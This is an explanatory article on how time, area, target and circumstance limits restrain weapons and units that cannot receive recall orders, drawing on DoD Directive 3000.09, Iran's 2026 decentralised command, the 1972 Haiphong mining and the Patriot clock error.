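# Built-in limits on delegated authority to use force when no recall order can arrive

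## Delegated authority, lost contact and built-in limits

Delegated engagement authority is permission that a commander gives in advance to a weapon, a crew or a unit to attack without asking again. Armed forces depend on it because no commander can look at every target. For example, a frigate captain may tell the watch officer to fire on any missile heading for the ship, or a brigade commander may assign a battalion a sector and let its officers choose targets inside it. The commander also states what the force should achieve and within which bounds, which is called the commander's intent. The commander can usually withdraw the permission by sending a recall order.

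Sometimes no recall order can arrive, so anything that will stop the attack must be in place before it starts. A built-in limit is a bound on time, place, target or circumstance that takes effect without any outside message, such as a mine's battery that runs flat, a boundary in a drone's memory, or a mandate that lapses on a set date. Such limits prevent attacks that nobody wants any longer, but they also prevent some that are still wanted.

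### Why a recall order fails

A recall order works only if someone with the right to withdraw the authority is alive and learns of a reason to do so. The signal must then reach the recipient, whose receiver must be on. The recipient must also have some way to check that the message is genuine, because otherwise an enemy could stop the attack with a forged recall. If any of these conditions is not met, the attack goes ahead.

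A jammer floods a receiver with noise on the frequency it uses. An enemy does this to cut a drone off from its pilot, but a recall order travels over the same link as the steering commands, so the jamming can also block an order that would have called off an attack on him. Distance and terrain can also break contact. Many drone links need a fairly clear line between the two antennas, so a low-flying aircraft loses contact behind a hill or beyond the horizon unless there is a relay in between. Radio silence, by contrast, is voluntary. A submarine or a raiding party stops transmitting because its signals would give away its position, and a submarine deep under water also receives very little. In that case the commander knows when he gives the order that he may be unable to change it.

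A headquarters can also lose its commanders. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran that on its first day killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the elite branch of the armed forces. According to The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* (2026), Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led the IRGC from 2007 to 2019, had split its command into 31 cells that could fight on if others fell. Each province has its own headquarters and chain of command. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute said in RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* that provincial commanders can make decisions when they lose contact with Tehran.

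On 1 March Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that military units were "independent and somewhat isolated" and were acting on general instructions given earlier. When asked about strikes on neighbouring Oman, he said that what had happened there "was not our choice" and that the government had already told the forces to be careful about their targets (Ada Derana, *Iran FM*, 2026). On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised (Fortune, 2026). He said in a televised address that the armed forces, with their commanders gone, had "acted on their own initiative" (Middle East Forum, *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles*, 2026).

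It is harder to establish whether Tehran had really lost control. Brigadier General Abolfazl Shekarchi, a spokesman for the General Staff, denied on 3 March that Iranian forces had attacked Omani territory or ports (Eghtesad Online, *Iran denies any attack on Omani soil*, 2026). Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies told RFE/RL that the scale of the Iranian barrages implied that the command system was still functioning, at least for the time being. A government that has hit its neighbours also has an obvious motive to blame units it could not reach. The episode is good evidence of how a state prepares its forces to fight without orders, but much weaker evidence that any particular strike happened because an order failed to arrive.

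An isolated unit cannot tell from silence alone whether headquarters has nothing to add or is trying to call the attack off. Someone has to decide beforehand which of the two the unit should assume.

### Weapons that select their own targets

Delegation to a crew leaves a person on the spot who can notice that something has changed and hold fire. Delegation to a weapon may remove that person, to a degree that depends on the type of weapon. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous weapon system designed to let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage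 only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to an aircraft chosen by a pilot is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated the steering. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the popular equivalents as a human "out of the loop" for full autonomy, "on the loop" for supervision, and "in the loop" for semi-autonomy.

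A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not, because tanks of that model might be anywhere.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A weapon is autonomous if, after a person has activated it, sensor readings that match a generalised target profile trigger the strike. The profile might be the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose which object will set off the strike, and probably will not know exactly when or where it will happen. The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, whereas the US department excludes them from its directive.

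When an operator-supervised system loses contact, the operator can no longer intervene, and the system either stops or continues unsupervised. This seldom matters much at present because, according to the ICRC, a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapon systems in real time, many of them are fixed in place, and armed forces generally use them only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. But weapons that need no operator are attractive, the Congressional Research Service notes, because they could work where communications are poor or absent. A recall order would also fail in those places.

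### Four kinds of limit, in two places

A hypothetical loitering munition will serve as a running example for comparing the limits. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that flies over an area, searches it with its own sensors and destroys itself by diving onto a target. The one in this example flies at 100 km/h and has no radio link. A commander sends it to look for armoured vehicles in a box 10 km by 10 km for four hours. The numbers are invented, but similar weapons exist. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* mentions the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and attack radar emitters, and the Russian V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous after it appeared in February 2025.

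Under the US definitions, the imaginary munition is an autonomous weapon system because "armoured vehicles" is a general class and no operator has selected a particular vehicle or formation. Without a link, it is also unsupervised. It crosses the box in six minutes and can fly 400 km in four hours, enough for forty crossings.

The commander's order already limits time (four hours), area (the box) and target class (armoured vehicles). It lacks a limit on circumstances, meaning a condition that must hold at the moment of attack. He might require that the vehicle be moving, that the munition's sensors detect no people on foot close by, or that the satellite navigation signal be good enough for the munition to locate the edge of its box. Other weapons can be barred from attacking when they lose their radio link. Here there is no link, so that rule would prevent the mission altogether.

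Each of these limits can be built into the weapon's hardware and software or set by the order and the law behind it. The four-hour limit might be an onboard clock that disables the warhead, or an instruction to launch only if the search will be over by 16:00. The instruction binds the launch crew, but it has no effect after launch unless someone has also set the clock. Target restrictions can also take either form. Anduril, an American arms manufacturer, sells a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself, but an operator must still make the final call to attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive that Just Security cites. The drone could do more than its users permit. Someone can remove a limit of this sort by changing the policy, perhaps under the pressure of a losing battle, but a policy change cannot enlarge a fuel tank that holds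 only four hours of fuel.

One advantage of limits in orders is that people can interpret them. A submarine captain whose orders allow attacks until Friday may reconsider after picking up a civilian broadcast on Wednesday that announces an armistice. The munition over its box can respond only to conditions that its designers and commander foresaw and that it has a sensor to detect.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a weapon or unit keeps carrying out a commander's intent after the commander has withdrawn it, events have made it outdated, or a review of it has come due. A late engagement is an attack made after the authority for it was withdrawn or should have been. Suppose a munition takes off at noon and something happens at one o'clock, with three hours of searching left. That event could be any of four kinds, which are different enough to need separate names.

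The facts may change after a commander gives an order. If the enemy battalion pulls out and a column of armoured ambulances drives in, the commander's wishes are the same, but the information behind them is wrong. Just Security describes a similar case with a semi-autonomous weapon. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear under the US definitions whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks nearby, since the group that a human selected no longer exists.

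The commander may change his mind even if the tanks are where he thought they were. Suppose that at one o'clock he agrees to a ceasefire and wants the munition back. Pezeshkian made a similar commitment in his address when he promised to halt attacks on neighbouring countries. If the units were as isolated as his government said, he had to reach them before he could keep that promise.

When a lawful successor replaces the leader who issued the orders, those orders normally stand, because armies would fall apart if they didn't. The successor gains the right to review them but cannot exercise it without a communication link. In Iran, the office of Supreme Leader passed to Mojtaba Khamenei, and as late as August 2026 Sharifi's *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* described six military appointments in 48 hours that were meant to close gaps in the chain of command. The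 Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei communication lines disrupted since Iran attacks, report says* relayed a claim from the opposition outlet Iran International that missile launches toward Israel may have followed pre-established protocols without coordination with Khamenei's office. The claim rests on one unnamed source, so it illustrates the problem more than it proves that the problem occurred.

Finally, the commander may want his orders to outlast his authority. For example, he might know at noon that he will lose his post at one, expect his successor to make peace, and launch because the munition will still be flying when the successor takes over. This differs from preparing forces to survive the loss of their headquarters, as Iran did, to keep the state's own policy going when nobody can confirm it. The two can be hard to tell apart, though, because instructions that a dead leader issued for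 a war of resistance may also constrain a living one who would prefer to negotiate.

### What each limit would stop

The expiry time is the moment at which authority or the ability to attack ends unless someone renews it. It ends the search at four o'clock, whether the reason for calling it off was a convoy, a ceasefire or a new commander. Between one and four, the munition can still fly 300 km and attack one vehicle. A fixed expiry time is useful because the munition can't detect a change of mind from what it sees in the search area. A tank looks the same to a camera before and after a ceasefire or a change of commander.

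The geofence is a stored boundary beyond which the munition may not fly or attack. Without one, a munition that strayed in a straight line from one o'clock could be 300 km away when its time ran out. The geofence does not prevent attacks inside the boundary, so its value depends on which area the commander's change of plan affects. It already protects a town 20 km to the east that he has decided to spare, but it does not enforce a ceasefire he has agreed to along the whole front. An area limit that excluded Omani territory would have prevented a stray strike there, assuming that the strike happened as Araghchi described it and that either the missile stored the limit or the isolated unit obeyed it.

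Restricting the target class helps mainly when the facts change, and only sometimes. If the sensor works properly, the restriction protects families fleeing through the box in cars, but not the armoured ambulances or friendly tanks that have advanced faster than planned. It is useless after a ceasefire or a handover, because the vehicles in the box still belong to the class.

Limits on circumstances come closer to what a person on the spot would do, because they respond to conditions at the moment of attack. A requirement that the vehicle be moving spares a tank that its crew has abandoned, but it also spares a tank lying in ambush, which the commander would want to hit. Each condition must also be something a sensor can detect, and a camera over the target area cannot detect that a commander in a distant capital has lost his post.

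Built-in limits are less effective against a commander who wants to outlast his authority, because he sets many of them himself. He can allow ten hours instead of four and make the permitted area as large as he likes. Only limits he cannot change, such as the munition's fuel supply or a rule set by someone else, can restrain him.

### Silence as a signal to stop or to continue

Designers can also decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. A simple remote-controlled drone with no onboard guidance drifts, lands or crashes when its link fails, so it becomes more or less harmless without being recalled. A persistent mine, one with no device to destroy or deactivate it, never had a link and goes on attacking whatever sets it off. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, falls between them. According to Just Security, earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after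 the data link dropped. The operator could then no longer abort the attack, but the weapon did not look for a new target.

If forces always stopped fighting when they lost contact, a lost link could not produce lock-in. But an enemy could then disarm every weapon within range of his jammer. That is tolerable for a single cheap drone, but for a whole army it would give the enemy a reason to attack headquarters first. If Iran's provincial commands had been under orders to cease fire when they lost contact with Tehran, killing Khamenei would have ended their resistance on the first day. If forces instead keep fighting after losing contact, an enemy gains little by cutting the link, but a commander who wants to stop them cannot do so until he restores it.

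The munition searching its box has some of the strengths of each design. It has no radio link to jam, and its search still ends at four o'clock. How safe it is after that depends on what happens to the warhead. If the warhead explodes harmlessly in the air or its fuse goes dead, the attack is over. If it lands in a field with the fuse still live, it behaves like a mine.

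## What laws and policies require

The commander in the running example chose four hours and a 10 km box himself. If he were American, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, would also apply. It requires testing, training and doctrine to provide "sufficient confidence" that such a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If the weapon cannot stay within these limits, it must terminate the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing.

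A weapon without a communications link cannot get further input from its operator, so it has to terminate the engagement. For a munition searching an assigned area, the rule therefore in effect requires built-in limits on time and area, although it does not prescribe a number of hours or a device such as a clock or geofence. A four-week search complies as fully as a four-hour one, as long as the weapon stops when the commander intended.

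The directive does not define "engagement", which leaves some room for dispute. If the word covers the whole search, the munition must stop at four o'clock, but if it covers only the final dive, which takes seconds, a munition still searching on the second day might comply. The broad reading makes better sense, since a dive of a few hundred metres doesn't need a geographic limit.

It is also unclear whether the commander's intentions count at launch or at the time of the strike, so the rule deals much better with a weapon that exceeds its orders than with a commander who changes them. Officials check a design long before anyone launches the weapon, so in practice they can only ask whether it will respect the bounds that a commander sets at launch. Suppose a commander launches a munition at noon and agrees to a ceasefire at one o'clock, and the munition destroys a tank at three. It has still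 finished within the time and area he gave it. The attack may not even be an "unintended engagement", which the directive defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, because he did intend it at noon.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The limit on area is fairly new. In the first version of the directive, which the US Department of Defense issued on 21 November 2012, the corresponding clause mentioned only a timeframe. A munition with a working four-hour clock and no geofence could have satisfied that clause.

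Other changes in the clause are smaller. In 2012 a weapon that could not finish in time had to "seek" operator input before continuing, and in 2023 it has to "obtain" it. The new wording rules out the argument that a weapon may continue after it has sent a request and received no reply. However, the 2012 measures were supposed to "ensure" the result, while the 2023 measures need only provide sufficient confidence in it. The newer standard is lower, but it more realistically reflects what testing can achieve.

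The 2012 version also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the weapons would not select and attack targets that an authorised human operator had not already chosen. If an operator had chosen one truck before jamming started, the drone could continue to that truck but could not switch to another. The 2023 version does not contain the sentence that set this requirement.

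An indirect rule has replaced it. A semi-autonomous weapon can now skip review by senior officials only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function as an autonomous weapon system. A drone that searches for new trucks when its link fails has such a mode, so it needs their approval. This is a smaller retreat than it looks, because the 2012 sentence was part of a list of weapons that could skip senior review, and senior officials could still approve weapons that did not fit it. Under both versions, the department can field a drone that chooses new targets after losing contact if those officials approve it.

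But the old sentence governed how the weapon had to be designed, while the new one depends on what its makers intend. For example, a drone that has lost its link might mistakenly switch from tracking the chosen truck to tracking the one behind it. In 2012, designers had an explicit duty to prevent this. It now falls under a general duty to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which include jamming and degraded communications. The 2023 glossary defines minimising them as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives, not as "never engaging targets".

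Neither version protects the truck that the operator selected and then wanted to spare. The earlier Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after its data link dropped, which would have been consistent with the 2012 sentence.

Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, called the 2023 changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". That seems fair for most weapons, but two of the changes are substantial for a weapon that may lose contact. The added area limit tightens the rules, while the removal of the lost-link sentence loosens them.

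Horowitz attributed the timing of the new version to a bureaucratic deadline. The department had to reissue the 2012 directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years, or it would lapse on 21 November 2022. The replacement took effect two months later, on 25 January 2023. The deadline prompted a review, but officials evidently did not think the old policy had already lapsed, because the replacement formally cancelled it.

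### Which weapons the rule reaches

Neither version of the directive gives a reason for excluding mines. Other rules cover them, including a 1907 convention on drifting sea mines and later treaty standards for self-destruct devices. But the exclusion leaves out the weapon most likely to remain active longer than its commander intended, since a persistent mine can kill a farmer ten years after a war.

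The directive also excludes unexploded ordnance. If the hypothetical munition lands with a live fuse, the directive presumably stops applying to it at that moment.

For weapons the directive covers, the level of review depends on whether the target is a specific target group or a general class. The 2012 version did not define "specific target group". A manufacturer could have argued that all the tanks of one model in a sector were a specific group, which would have made its weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Under the 2023 definition, a model of tank is not such a group, so the munition over its box needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. This requirement can be waived in cases of urgent military need.

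At the development stage, those officials must verify that the weapon will complete its engagements within the intended time and area. The fielding checklist omits this requirement. It covers matters such as whether operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, but these precautions are useful only if someone can still reach the weapon. A weapon that the department develops itself must pass both reviews. One that it buys ready-made would seem to face only the fielding review, in which case no senior official has a specific duty to check the time and area limits, though the general clause still applies.

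The directive's treatment of homing missiles shows how much it relies on limits in orders. A missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if procedures "maximize the probability" that, when its seeker switches on, the only targets in view are those an operator has selected. If a crew fires such a missile at a flotilla 200 km away and it flies at 900 km/h, it arrives after about 13 minutes, in which a ship doing 55 km/h can move 12 km. To keep the missile from finding a different ship, the directive relies on the crew's judgment of whether other ships may enter that area in the meantime, and it does not require anything on board to enforce the crew's choice of target.

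Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review because an operator supervises them. In 2012 this exemption covered the local defence of crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version of the directive extends it to weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against attack by other objects. The extension makes sense for an uncrewed boat facing a swarm, but the supervisor of the boat's gun usually works by radio. If the radio fails, the gun loses the supervision that justified the exemption. The directive has no specific instruction for that case. Its general clause would require the gun to stop once it could no longer keep to the intended time and area, but the gun might go on firing within those limits.

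### The revision ordered in 2026

All of this is departmental policy, which the executive branch can rewrite without Congress. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The order is in the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11).

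By early December 2026, no revised text or reliable report that the department had issued one appears to have become public. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the text without publishing it. The 2023 wording remains the latest public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the time-and-area clause has survived.

NSPM-11 does not address limits of time or area. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" in the memorandum means the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a commander loses when the link fails. "Robustness" includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which could as easily be a reason for a weapon cut off from its operator to continue as to stop. An update based only on these terms would leave open what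 the weapon should do when nobody can correct it. However, the update must also ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command, and a weapon that keeps executing an order after the commander has withdrawn it would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that its forces depend on, or materially modify it without official knowledge and approval. An expiry time that a commander sets and renews would not conflict with this requirement. But if the manufacturer had to supply the renewal code, it could disarm the weapon by withholding the code, which the White House evidently wants to prevent.

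A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would preserve existing safeguards. In the letter (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026), he describes the directive as ensuring that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". This slightly overstates the directive, which lets the commander make the area as large as he likes. Gallego's most practical argument is that American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, and a government might withdraw them after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. He adds that an adversary could provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. On this argument, a limit can be worth having even if it means missing some targets.

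Others want the revision to go further. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If the department agreed, the time-and-area clause could apply to that software as well as to the munitions it directs. That would matter for lock-in, because a four-hour limit on each drone achieves little if the software keeps sending new drones after the same class of target. Noah Tan argued more cautiously in Just Security in July that the directive's definitions need an update, not an overhaul.

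Congress could put limits into law, which the department could not revise by itself. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a Senate panel has backed rules on the subject, but its approval has no legal force. The annual defence authorisation bill, which usually carries such provisions, was still unfinished on 17 November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The House had passed its version, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate version, S. 4784, would also authorise a new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, but it had not come up for debate after a procedural vote failed. Staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, would have to start again.

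### Fixed limits or judgment in context

The International Committee of the Red Cross would restrict commanders more tightly than the Pentagon does. Since 2021 it has asked states to adopt new binding rules banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes a combination of limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces may use them. It also wants humans to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

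The imaginary munition would easily meet part of this list. Armoured vehicles are military objects by nature, four hours and 100 square kilometres are definite bounds, and a single warhead limits the scale. But the Red Cross also suggests using such weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, so a village inside the area would be a problem. The missing radio would be another, since nobody could intervene after launch. The Red Cross intends limits on time and area to accompany human supervision, but a commander facing a jammer may want them to replace it.

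Governments have discussed similar limits in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular kinds of arms. Their group of experts works by consensus, so any participating state can block an agreement. In 2023 the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. This wording lets each state decide when limits are necessary. The group has since negotiated over a draft called the rolling text. Versions of the draft combine such limits with a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

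The emphasis on context reflects a long-standing American position. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every case, because the right level differs between weapons, between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Russia has gone further, arguing that the existing law of war is sufficient.

There are good practical reasons for flexible time limits. A missile-defence gun on a warship may need to stay switched on for weeks, and a four-hour limit designed for loitering munitions would leave the ship exposed while doing little to protect civilians, who are rare in the open sea. Four hours could also be far too long over a town. An enemy who read a fixed limit in a published treaty could hide his vehicles until the time ran out.

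The Red Cross agrees that the law depends on context, and argues that this is a reason for limits. The law of war requires an attacker to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage of a particular attack. A commander can judge this for the next four hours in an area he has just examined, but hardly for a month across a whole province, because he does not know who will be there. On this view, limits on time and area make contextual judgment possible, and they can differ from weapon to weapon.

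This answers the objection about the warship, since the Red Cross proposal sets no universal number of hours. It does less to answer the objection about the enemy who waits, because an enemy who discovers any time limit can wait for it to expire. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should have the final say on the limits. Under the American rule, the commander's own intentions set them, so a commander may let a weapon operate for a month across a whole province if it can stay within those limits and the law of war permits it. The Red Cross wants an outside rule that could prohibit this.

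## Expiry times

The commander in the running example gave his munition four hours, but that limit is vague until someone decides when the count begins, what can pause or restart it, and what happens to the warhead at the end. Armed forces rely on four kinds of time limit: an energy supply that runs down, an onboard timer, a date in the order, and a permission that lapses unless someone renews it.

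### Four kinds of clock

A munition cannot refuel in the air, so its fuel sets an approximate expiry time, counted from launch. A headwind or a faster search shortens the flight. Designers may also add a fuel reserve, so a munition sold as a four-hour weapon might stay up for four and a half. When the engine stops, the munition comes down with its warhead intact unless something else has disarmed it. A flat battery can be safer, because a fuse that needs electricity can no longer fire, but the explosive is still there and a passer-by cannot tell whether the battery is dead.

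A timer can act directly on the warhead. American scatterable mines, which are spread by aircraft, artillery or ground dispensers, blow themselves up after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the system, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The shock of firing and the spin of the shell start arming an artillery-delivered anti-tank mine, which is live within two minutes. Some self-destruct times are set at the factory. The artillery-delivered ADAM mine lasts either 4 or 48 hours, according to the National Academies, and every mine in a shell has the same time. A commander who needs the ground closed for six hours must fire a second batch of 4-hour mines or accept a closure 42 hours longer than needed.

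A timer can count elapsed time or follow the time of day. If the munition in the example takes off an hour late, at one o'clock, a four-hour timer lets it search until five, while a time-of-day limit of four o'clock stops it on schedule. A time-of-day limit suits a ceasefire that begins at a fixed hour, but it depends on the time being set correctly. If a crew in a country three hours ahead of universal time enters 16:00 local time into a weapon that runs on universal time, the search ends three hours late.

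An order can state when it expires. An air headquarters issues an air tasking order, which assigns missions for a set period, normally 24 hours, until the next one replaces it. The limit works because crews know when the period ends and respect it, as the bombs themselves do not change. Temporary rules of engagement, instructions on when forces may fire, work in the same way if they have an end date, but some end with an event instead. Moorer (1969), then head of the US Navy, sent the defence secretary a plan for mining the North Vietnamese port of Haiphong. Its rules of engagement for forces supporting the mining gave no end date, so someone would have had to tell those forces that the operation was over. The general instructions that Iran's foreign minister described in March 2026 would cause the same problem if they had no end date, because an isolated unit could not tell that they had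 lapsed.

Under one of Moorer's rules, if an anti-aircraft missile missed, the ship was to destroy it five seconds after its closest approach to the target. But the ship had to send the command by radio, so this time limit would have failed if the radio link did.

When authority expires unless renewed, losing the radio link ends the attack instead of prolonging it. The Modular Pack Mine System is a box that throws out 21 mines, which the factory sets to self-destruct after four hours. FAS describes a hand-held radio with which one soldier can blow up the mines at once or restart the countdown up to three times, so the field lasts about 16 hours at most. If an enemy jams the radio, the mines destroy themselves within about four hours of the last restart. A commander who changes his mind can also let them expire without using the radio. The drawback is that an enemy can clear the field by jamming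 for long enough.

### The one-hour rule of 1907

States wrote an expiry time into law long before weapons had electronic clocks. Both sides laid many sea mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, and according to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, this made governments want rules to protect neutral trade. They adopted the convention in October 1907, and it entered into force in January 1910. In the text that the U.S. State Department publishes, Article 1 forbids unanchored automatic contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them, unless they are designed to become harmless within an hour of leaving the layer's control.

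The one-hour limit for a drifting mine begins when control ends, which may be after the mine is laid. The convention does not define control, so a captain who stayed close to his mines might argue that the hour had not begun. The time limit also restricts how far a live mine can drift after control ends, to about 4 km in a current of 4 km/h. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, but Article 1 sets no time limit for one whose mooring holds.

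It is hard to say how well navies observed the rule because, according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has not strictly applied in any war since 1907. The convention applies only if all the belligerents are parties to it. Bulgaria, for example, signed in 1907 and entered the First World War in 1915, but Verdragenbank's *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, shows no ratification. The article also finds that the convention does not cover influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, noise or pressure without contact. It nevertheless concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

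The American mining of Haiphong is some evidence for that conclusion. The mines were influence mines, and Moorer's 1969 plan described the traditional laws of war as obsolete for such a case and relied on self-defence. But according to *Damn the Torpedoes*, an official U.S. Navy history, the navy planners who prepared the operation in 1972 believed the convention required them to remove the mines afterwards, and they chose the mines with that in mind.

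### Haiphong, 1972–1973

About 90 per cent of North Vietnam's seaborne imports passed through the Haiphong port complex. Moorer's plan to mine the port allowed Washington to cancel the operation until 15 minutes before the aircraft took off, provided that the carriers received and understood the message. Nobody could switch the mines off by radio after the drop, so the plan relied on two settings, one for when the mines would become live and one for when they would stop.

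The Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* recounts that on 8 May 1972 nine aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* laid 36 magnetic mines, each weighing 1,000 pounds, in the approaches to Haiphong. The petty officer in charge of assembling the mines told Navy Times (*Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor*, 2020) that his team worked for about 44 hours and set the arming device for a three-day delay. The delay gave foreign ships time to leave. Destructors, which were ordinary bombs with a mine fuse, could wait at most 24 hours before arming, so the 1969 plan called for aircraft to lay extra fields of them no earlier than 48 hours after the first mines, to keep them from becoming live while ships still had permission to sail.

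Traffic stopped almost at once, although the mines were still harmless. Greer (1997), in *The 1972 Mining of Haiphong Harbor*, writes that no ship left, but AP (1972) reported that five did during the grace period and that 31 foreign merchant ships remained. Twenty-seven stayed in port for the rest of the year.

The mines would sterilise themselves, meaning self-destruct or go inert, in less than six months. Moorer had expected to replace sea mines after about four months and destructors after about two. Aircraft reseeded the fields several times, and Greer puts the total at over 11,000 mines. Reseeding renewed the fields, but it was expensive because it needed new flights over the coast. Because the mines expired, the port would reopen by itself if Washington stopped sending aircraft.

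The United States last reseeded the minefields late in 1972, after peace talks had broken down. On 27 January 1973 it signed a protocol in which it promised to neutralise the mines. It no longer wanted to keep the port closed, but some mines were still live, so the navy planned its sweeps to enter each area after the mines there had expired. By 13 June every mine was past its latest sterilisation date. Mines could therefore have stayed live for up to four and a half months after the protocol was signed, but the navy knew the date by which they would expire.

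Helicopters towing magnetic gear began to sweep the main channel on 27 February. No mine exploded in the first days, as journalists on both sides noted. One exploded on 9 March, and the official history calls it the only mine swept in the operation. The navy also sent a ship full of foam through the channel eight times to check that it was safe. The clearance cost nearly $21 million, more than double the cost of laying the mines.

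Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, who commanded the sweep, wrote that its objective "was largely accomplished prior to laying the mines", when crews set the self-destruct time. The evidence supports his main point, that thousands of mines had stopped being a danger without anyone touching them, but it doesn't show how many stopped on time. The sweep crews deliberately arrived after the expiry dates, so a mine that expired a week late could have done so before they got there. McCauley also warned against drawing general conclusions, because his force knew the position, type and settings of every mine.

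### How clocks fail

Even when a timer works, its expiry time can vary. The U.S. Army's *TM 9-1345-203-12*, a manual for a small hand-placed mine called the M86, gives the mine's self-destruct time as four hours plus 0 to 20 per cent, so the mine may explode at any point in a 48-minute window. For troops who want to cross the ground afterwards, the expiry time is the end of that window.

Temperature can greatly widen the spread. Below −25 °F (about −32 °C), the mine may blow up within five minutes or later than its programmed time, according to the same manual. An early explosion endangers the soldier who has just placed the mine, and a late one endangers anyone relying on the four-hour limit. A U.S. Defense Department specification for an artillery-delivered mine covers both errors by requiring that the mine not self-destruct before a minimum time and, if still intact, not function at all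 after a maximum time.

A weapon can also go off before its expiry time for reasons unrelated to its timer, so a commander who counts on a minefield lasting until then can lose it without warning. On 4 August 1972, American pilots saw more than two dozen mines explode in the sea south of Haiphong, according to UCAR's *A 1972 solar storm triggered a Vietnam War mystery* (2018). The earliest self-destruct time was still 30 days away, according to The Conversation's *Blasts from the past*. The navy soon suspected a solar storm, which disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and could set off a magnetic fuse, and it replaced the lost mines.

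The best-documented clock error in a weapon system instead stopped a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from engaging an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by congressional auditors at the GAO, traces the failure to this error.

The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second and then converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits for the number. It lost about 0.000000095 seconds on each tenth. After 100 hours it had counted 3.6 million tenths, and the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. The radar used the time to predict where a Scud would appear next and looked only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. A missile flying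 at about 2 km a second covers almost 700 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO calculated how the gate drifted away from the target:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A Patriot battery's radar looks for its target within an area called the range gate. After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the gate had shifted by half its width, and the system could no longer track a Scud. The Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours.

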